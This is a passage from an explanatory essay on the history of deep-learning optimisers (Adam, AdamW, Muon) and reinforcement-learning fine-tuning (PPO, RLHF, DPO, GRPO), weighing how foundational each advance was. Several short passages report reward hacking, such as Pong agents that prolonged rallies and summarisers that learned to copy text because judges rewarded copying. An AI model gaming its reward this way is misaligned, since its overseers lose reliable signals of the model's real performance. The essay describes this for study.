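An earlier version of the paper won one of the three best-paper awards at ICLR in 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). But most people kept using Adam, which still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026). Several things probably explain this. Adam's default β₂ of 0.999 gives it a much longer memory than the 0.1 in the example. Reddi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed settings of the usual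 kind, there is a problem on which Adam fails, but they agreed that a large β₂ helps in practice. Neural networks also don't have convex losses, so even a correct proof would not have covered them, as Kingma and Ba acknowledged. And AMSGrad's theoretical advantage was less secure than it looked, because Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in its proof too.

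Researchers thus spent a decade building on a method whose published guarantee was wrong. If an AI system invents an optimiser that trains networks well, rejecting it because its theory is faulty would be inconsistent.

### What AdamW altered

Developers often shrink all of a model's parameters slightly at each step, which makes the model less likely to memorise its training data. Two common methods are weight decay, which subtracts a small fraction of each parameter directly, and L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss and so adds λθ to the gradient. With SGD the two are equivalent once λ is rescaled, and software libraries treated them as the same.

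Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they are not equivalent with Adam. The penalty's gradient goes through the same division by √v̂ as everything else. If two parameters have the same value but √v̂ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, the penalty shrinks the second a hundred times as strongly. AdamW keeps the shrinking outside the division:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\alpha\, \hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

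Here η_t is a schedule that scales the whole step during training. On image recognition, Loshchilov and Hutter report a 15% relative improvement in test error, which made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum on tasks where it had usually performed worse. Developers could also tune the step size and the decay almost independently. AdamW became the standard for language models, but it is clearly a refinement, because it moves one term and leaves Adam's principle unchanged.

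### What later optimisers added

By 2020, researchers had proposed well over a hundred optimisers for deep learning. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) tested 15 popular ones on eight problems, from a simple mathematical function to predicting the next character of *War and Peace*. They tried four amounts of tuning and four schedules for the step size, and repeated the best settings with ten random seeds, for a total of 53,760 training runs.

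No optimiser consistently beat Adam in Schmidt and colleagues' benchmark, though a variant of momentum often did better on images and RMSProp did best on text. Running several optimisers with their default settings and keeping the best result worked about as well as carefully tuning one. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the field was in danger of "being drowned by noise" and urged researchers to stop making small variations. They tested no transformers, so a method that didn't stand out in their benchmark could still be valuable for language models.

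In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on transformers of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest. They measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser needed. Because the compared models were the same size, this ratio is close to a compute-equivalent gain, but it leaves out the extra work per step, which earlier studies had put below 10% for well-written code.

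Many of the alternatives to AdamW had been claimed to be twice as fast, but much of that speed-up came from weak baselines. Several papers had copied AdamW's step size from the recipe for GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters by changing that one number. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved scores on downstream tests. The average over ten tests was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the fastest alternatives. Testing only small models would therefore have overstated the benefit of switching from AdamW.

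Lion, an optimiser that an automated search discovered, was among the ten. It moves every parameter by the same distance and uses an average of past gradients only to choose the direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\beta_2 m_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t\big)$$

Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per parameter instead of two. Wen and colleagues found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but that its disadvantage widened as models grew. They also found that Lion worked best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW, so a test that gave both the same settings would have been unfair to one of them. On this evidence, Lion is a competitive optimiser, but it does not generally train language models faster than AdamW.

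### Muon

The alternatives that did best against AdamW all exploit the fact that most of a network's parameters sit in matrices. Adam treats a matrix as a list of unrelated numbers, whereas Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a whole.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, its singular value. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths. Muon first averages the gradients of a weight matrix into M, as momentum does, and then replaces M with UVᵀ, which contains the same patterns, all with strength 1. Suppose that the average is

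$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has two patterns. The strong one, with strength 2, responds to the sum of two inputs, and the weak one, with strength 0.02, responds to their difference. If M were the first gradient, Adam would turn every entry into 1, which keeps the strong pattern and erases the weak one completely. Muon produces

$$UV^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

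in which both patterns have strength 1. Muon thus does for patterns what Adam does for single parameters, which is to let a weak signal count as much as one a hundred times stronger.

Muon doesn't calculate the patterns explicitly. It scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1 and then repeats a short sequence of matrix multiplications, known as a Newton–Schulz iteration. A simple version is

$$X \leftarrow 1.5\,X - 0.5\,XX^{T}X$$

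Each round changes every strength s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the patterns unchanged. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a longer formula with tuned coefficients, and the result is approximate.

The idea has a close precursor in Shampoo, a 2018 method that keeps running statistics on the rows and columns of each gradient matrix. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo without the running averages gives exactly UVᵀ. Muon's main contribution was to get this effect efficiently, without storing the statistics. Developers who use Muon normally still use AdamW, a competing optimiser, for the parameters that don't form suitable matrices.

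Muon's first successes were in speed contests, where, according to Jordan and colleagues, it improved the record for training a model to the level of the small version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens of text. *MuonAll* (2025) lists the two changes that made this possible, AdamW-style weight decay and careful adjustment of each update's size. Moonshot later used a variant for Kimi K2. PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, now includes Muon, with an option to reuse settings already tuned for AdamW.

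Nobody disputes that Muon works at that scale, but its advantage there is uncertain. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their runs and predicted that Muon would end up slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is an extrapolation to almost six times the size of their largest model. In July 2026, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA reported results from beyond that point. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and with 72 billion parameters on 1 trillion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the other columns are averages over several tests:

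| Model | Optimiser | Tokens per batch | MMLU | Coding | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

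Most of the differences are small, and on maths the larger model did worse with Muon. The most notable difference is in how the optimisers handle large batches. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon lost little with batches three times as large. Larger batches let more chips share the work and reduce the number of updates, so training can take less time. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure this benefit, because the total computation stays about the same.

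The batch size may also explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues tuned it for AdamW, and in one small model they settled on about half a million tokens, a fiftieth of NVIDIA's smallest setting. Muon may therefore offer little to a laboratory that can train with small batches, but a good deal to one that spreads a single run over thousands of chips. It is less clear how much computation Muon adds at that scale. *Dion* (2025) contests a theoretical estimate of only 0.5% for a 405-billion-parameter model, because Moonshot's implementation repeats some of the work on different chips. Khona and colleagues have since written code that avoids splitting the matrices between chips where possible.

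Muon may not keep its lead for long. In NVIDIA's tests, an improved version of SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, slightly outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues also found that SOAP overtook Muon when they trained small models on much more text than usual.

### The five questions for Adam and Muon

Kingma and Ba knew AdaGrad, RMSProp and momentum, and they credit the first two as starting points in their paper. They added the way of combining the averages and the correction for the averages starting at zero. If there is a new principle in this line of work, it is the separate step size for each parameter, which AdaGrad already had. Adaptive optimisation as a whole therefore has a stronger claim to be foundational than Adam does alone. Muon builds on Shampoo in a similar way.

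People chose the problem in every case, but the choice was hardly original, since anyone who trains networks wants to train them faster. Jordan's group worked partly on speed records, where the goal and the scoring were fixed in advance. AI agents often get the same kind of task, so the fact that an agent's optimiser came out of a contest is not enough reason to dismiss it.

The ideas also came from people, and very few were involved. Adam, for example, had two authors. Unlike the transformer, each of these methods fits into a few lines of algebra. A program could write such a rule and test it on a small network with little compute, which makes optimisers a natural target for automated search.

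The early tests of Adam were tiny by current standards. One of Kingma and Ba's networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and their results did not show that Adam would work on models that take millions of times more computation to train. They also did not measure how much computation Adam saves over SGD in a transformer. The evidence for Muon at large scale is much stronger, and it suggests a modest saving in computation, with a larger benefit for big batches.

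Adam and AdamW became the default across most of deep learning, and a decade of attempts to replace them brought less improvement than claimed. Muon has begun to attract the same kind of follow-up work. Khona and colleagues list ten variants, and one of them, NorMuon, appeared at ICML in July 2026, according to the references in *Monarch-Muon* (2026), a still newer variant. Muon departs from Adam's parameter-by-parameter principle, but Shampoo had already done so. Muon's measured gains are also not yet large, so it currently looks more like a successful refinement of Shampoo than a new foundation.

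## Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, which doesn't necessarily make it useful. Popescu-Belis points out that GPT-3 did not learn from its training text that an answer should follow a question, so it might rephrase the question instead. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning addresses this by rewarding useful outputs. Several groups developed the method between 2017 and 2025, whereas Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in a single paper.

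### Policy gradients and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Ordinary gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a game score or a person's verdict on a finished text doesn't provide one. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by sampling actions and then making the successful ones more probable:

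$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s the situation and a the action. Â is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict future reward.

Sampling is slow, so researchers would like to use each batch of samples for several updates. But after the first update the samples come from an outdated policy, and reusing them often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. An earlier method, TRPO, set a strict limit on the change but was complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler limit. Their method, PPO, uses the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under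 the old one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r\hat A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

With ε = 0.2, the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not, so the gradient for that token disappears. If an update has instead lowered the probability, to 0.05 for example, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, and the gradient can still raise it.

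Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, keeping everything else the same. Clipping scored 0.82 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best version with a penalty on large changes scored 0.74, and the version with no limit scored −0.39, mainly because one robot did far worse than random. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30 games, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the best final score in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO. PPO was attractive mainly because it worked reasonably well and took only a few lines of code to add. It has since become one of the most popular methods that learn from the current policy's own actions, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

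### Learning a reward from human comparisons

PPO needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can recognise a good result, but they can't judge all of the millions of actions that training requires. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore trained a network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

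A person watched two clips of one to two seconds and picked the better one. The reward model gave each clip a score r, and the probability that the person would prefer clip A to clip B was

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which works much like chess ratings. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

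On eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true score. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave uneven results. In Q*bert, for example, the agent never got past the first level. The most persuasive demonstration was a backflip, for which no score existed. A simulated robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

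Christiano and colleagues also found that a reward model can go out of date. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to Akrour and others, who had used it on much simpler problems in 2012 and 2014. They present their own contribution as scaling it to deep networks. They didn't use PPO, which Schulman's team published a month later.

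### From robots to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the two lines of work together. They used PPO and a reward model to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model ρ:

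$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y the output. If fine-tuning makes an output 100 times more probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46. The average of the logarithm of this probability ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Jaques and others, who had used it to fine-tune music and dialogue models.

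Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach a language model a style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% when it was vivid description. Training worked less well for summaries, where the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source after 60,000 comparisons. People liked these summaries better than human-written ones, but not better than the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so the models may have learned to copy because those judges rewarded it.

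In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put much of their effort into training and supervising the contractors who judged summaries. They answered the contractors' questions in a chat room and checked their judgements throughout. The contractors ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length.

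Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Nine answers give 36 pairs.
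3. PPO trained the model against this reward, with the drift penalty.

People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. By Davidson and colleagues' measure, this would be a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100 if both models had been trained on the same amount of text. But that figure overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions and part of the improvement came from imitating contractors' answers. Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time, and to a model that had only imitated the contractors' answers about 73% of the time. The last comparison comes closest to isolating the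 effect of the last two training steps.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining updates into the PPO training greatly reduced the decline. Popescu-Belis credits fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with making ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022 possible.

### DPO as a simplification

InstructGPT's last step needs four networks: the model in training, a copy of the original, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that two are enough. Their method, DPO, begins with the objective that earlier work already used, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Researchers already knew the exact solution:

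$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the original probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the results sum to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

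The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model, where y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the other one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The bracket is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the preferred answer to the other. The loss is still high, so training continues to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

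DPO is mathematically elegant, but it simplifies an existing method rather than laying a new foundation. It keeps the objective, the comparison formula and the kind of data that InstructGPT used. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes it as a way to simplify training. In their own tests, on models with at most 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO in controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

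PPO and DPO share an ideal solution but can still produce different models. PPO keeps scoring new answers from the model as it changes, while standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset. A later experiment by DeepSeek suggests that the fixed dataset may be a handicap in long training runs. Because DPO's loss is a one-line formula, it became an obvious target for automated search, which later produced a variant called DiscoPOP.

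### Rewards from checkable answers

Some tasks don't need human judges because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed the best-known method for such tasks in two steps.

The first was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO's value function is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end of an answer. GRPO drops it. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

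$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

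Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the rest of the objective follows PPO. If three of the four answers were correct instead, each correct answer would receive +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an answer with the rarer outcome always gets more weight. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

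DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 64 answers per question. The reward still came from a trained model rather than a direct check of the answers. The gains were useful but modest. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning did not cover.

The second step had a much larger effect. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied GRPO to its large pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen large-scale training produce models that exploited flaws in the reward. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with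 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, although the reward didn't explicitly favor length. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using more computation on each question. A compute-equivalent gain based on training alone leaves out this part.

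R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the finished model, R1, in more stages, including imitation of selected outputs and a second round of reinforcement learning. It used human-preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in late 2024, but had published few details of its method, so part of DeepSeek's contribution was showing others how to build such a model.

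### How much later variants add

Researchers have since modified GRPO in many ways. The references in *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) alone include versions based on whole sequences, trees of partial answers and several layers of self-correction. DAPO, one of the better-known variants, combines several modifications, according to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). Among other changes, it uses separate upper and lower limits for clipping, leaves out groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and gives every token equal weight.

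The equal weighting matters because the original GRPO averages over each answer first. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the penalty that a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Most reinforcement learning libraries now offer the equal weighting, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026).

Some of the most important changes have been removals:

| Method | Networks needed during training |
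|---|---|
| PPO in InstructGPT | Model, original model, reward model, value function |
| DPO | Model, original model |
| GRPO in DeepSeekMath | Model, reference model, reward model |
| GRPO in R1-Zero | Model, reference model |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | Model |

*Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both use the last version, which drops the penalty. This makes sense when a program checks the answers. A reward model becomes unreliable as the text drifts away from its training data, but a program can check that the answer to 7 + 5 is 12 however the model got there.

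Even PPO's clipping is partly dispensable. DeepSeekMath updated the model only once per batch of samples. The old and new policies are identical when that update is computed, so their probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, which allows ratios of up to 11 and makes the lower limit meaningless, because a ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek found that the setting still mattered, because a low value blocked learning from many tokens and a high one could make training unstable.

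There is little evidence from controlled comparisons. In Schulman and colleagues' robot tests, having some limit on the size of updates mattered far more than which limit it was. DeepSeek compared several methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model clearly beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model, although the difference appeared only later in training. GRPO did better still, probably because it also learns from wrong answers. But the comparison did not include PPO, so it doesn't measure what GRPO's change added beyond saving memory.

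It is uncertain how much the newer variants add when tuning and computation are equal. Matching the number of training steps does not make a comparison fair, because some variants use more computation per step. For example, if a model gets a question right 90% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 answers will contain only correct ones. A method that discards those groups must generate about 23% more answers to fill the same number of groups. Variants that encourage longer answers also use more computation per step. Wen and colleagues found that the claimed advantages of new optimisers shrank once AdamW was properly tuned, and the claimed advantages of these variants could easily shrink too. A variant's results in the paper that introduces it are therefore weak evidence of a large gain.

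### Whether training creates abilities or brings them out

DeepSeek's papers support different answers to whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* claims that it led to new reasoning patterns, such as checking earlier steps and trying alternatives. One sign was that the model suddenly used the word "wait" more often when reconsidering its work. *DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, had concluded that reinforcement learning seemed to improve results by making correct answers more likely to surface, without improving "fundamental capabilities".

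The earlier conclusion rests on two measures. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct, and Maj@K is the share for which the most common answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. In 64 attempts it will almost certainly be right at least once, but its most common answer will usually be wrong. If training raises the 30% to 60%, Maj@64 improves while Pass@64 barely changes. DeepSeek found this pattern in its 7-billion-parameter model, where reinforcement learning raised Maj@K but not Pass@K.

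GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. If it samples 16 answers per problem, a correct answer with a probability of 1% will appear in about 15% of groups, but one with a probability of one in a million will appear in only one group in 62,500, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME doesn't show that reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities, because the original model might have solved many of the same problems given enough attempts. Its growing use of "wait" when rechecking its work doesn't show this either, since the model must have occasionally used the word that way before training could reinforce it. However, DeepSeekMath limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero could eventually use 65,536, so the earlier experiment left little room for long reasoning. DeepSeek also suggested that training on familiar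 questions might explain why Pass@K, the share of problems solved at least once in K attempts, did not rise.

The distinction also blurs for long problems. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about twice in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. The model could already do each step most of the time, but in practice its ability to solve the whole problem is new. The evidence from DeepSeekMath is good reason to think that short training mostly brings out existing abilities, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training can do.

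### The five questions

Most of the components already existed. The comparison formula dates from 1952, policy gradients were well established by 2017, and Christiano, Ziegler and their colleagues credit earlier work for the basic approach to learning from preferences and for the drift penalty. Their contribution was to make these parts work together on large networks and open-ended tasks.

Choosing the problem was a larger part of the invention than it was for Adam. In 2017 it was far from obvious that researchers should teach agents goals that nobody could write down. Christiano and colleagues worked on this partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue badly specified goals. Research agents that post-train small models are usually given a benchmark to improve, so they don't have to choose the problem.

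The ideas came from people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Stanford and DeepSeek, among others. These groups overlapped somewhat, since Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers that lead from the robot backflip to InstructGPT. But no single team foresaw the whole path. The 2017 papers contain no language models, and GRPO came from an attempt to save memory.

PPO's early robot comparison used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand parameters. The largest InstructGPT model was more than ten million times bigger. Researchers ran intermediate experiments during the five years between the two, and some failed in instructive ways, as with the copied summaries.

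The approach is now a standard part of training language models, and its use has spread beyond chat and mathematics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which uses GRPO to train models to repair software. The approach therefore passes the tests of size, breadth and later use, even though developers have replaced or removed many of its original parts. The foundational advance is the combined method, and none of the papers behind it would clearly have qualified when published. Someone judging the backflip experiment alone in 2017 could reasonably have called it an incremental refinement of Akrour's work.

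## How much of the progress came from a few ideas

Many refinements followed the transformer, adaptive optimisers and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Most added little on their own, but together they might have added a great deal. The larger the share of progress in language models that came from refinements, the more of human researchers' work an AI system could match by refining alone. Two groups have measured how much of the gain in pretraining efficiency came from the transformer. One puts it at about a fifth and the other at nearly three quarters.

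### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, worked from the published results of 231 language models. They used a scaling law that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They then assumed that each year of research has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors, so a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2016 trained on more text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit.

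Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers often attach to the period from 2012. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years would give gains of 17 million-fold and 190-fold respectively. Ho and colleagues also warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models.

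To isolate the transformer's effect, they assumed that it lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. That is equivalent to a 7.2-fold reduction in computation (interval 3.3 to 45.7). Because gains multiply, researchers usually use logarithms to divide the credit. If two changes each bring a tenfold gain, the total is a hundredfold and each gets half the credit, because log 10 is half of log 100. The transformer's share of the 22,000-fold total gain is therefore log 7.2 ÷ log 22,000, or about 20%.

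This method can hardly detect a gain that depends on scale. In the fitted equation, the transformer's advantage is 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOPs and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵, so it barely changes with a thousand times more computation. Versions of the equation with changing exponents predicted the data nearly as well, so the published results could not establish whether the advantage depends on scale.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

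Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
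| SwiGLU instead of an older non-linear function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | below 1.05 |

They also built a "retro" transformer, in which they reverted the normalisation, position encoding, non-linear function and schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern transformer's gain over an LSTM was also smaller than the product of the separate gains, at 7.9 times rather than 21.7.

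Their explanation is that parts of a modern design depend on one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing engines in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. For the same reason, adding up the gains claimed in separate papers is likely to overestimate progress. The size of the effect is less certain, because reading the gains off individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for the retro transformer and 5.9 for the LSTM.

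Either way, the tested changes together bring less than a tenfold gain in small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that the changes they didn't test add less than another factor of ten. All the changes together would then explain less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain.

### A gain that grows with scale

They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Each family followed the scaling law L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α), with these values:

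| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Moving from the LSTM to the transformer raised the scaling exponent by a third, while the refinements since 2017 barely changed it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to about 26-fold at the harder target of 4.4.

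The second scale-dependent change concerns how developers spend a budget. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more training text, but not both. In 2020 Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and others, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Their fitted law was

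$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the two recommendations work out as follows:

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 41 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 323 billion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Total loss | 2.23 | 2.14 |

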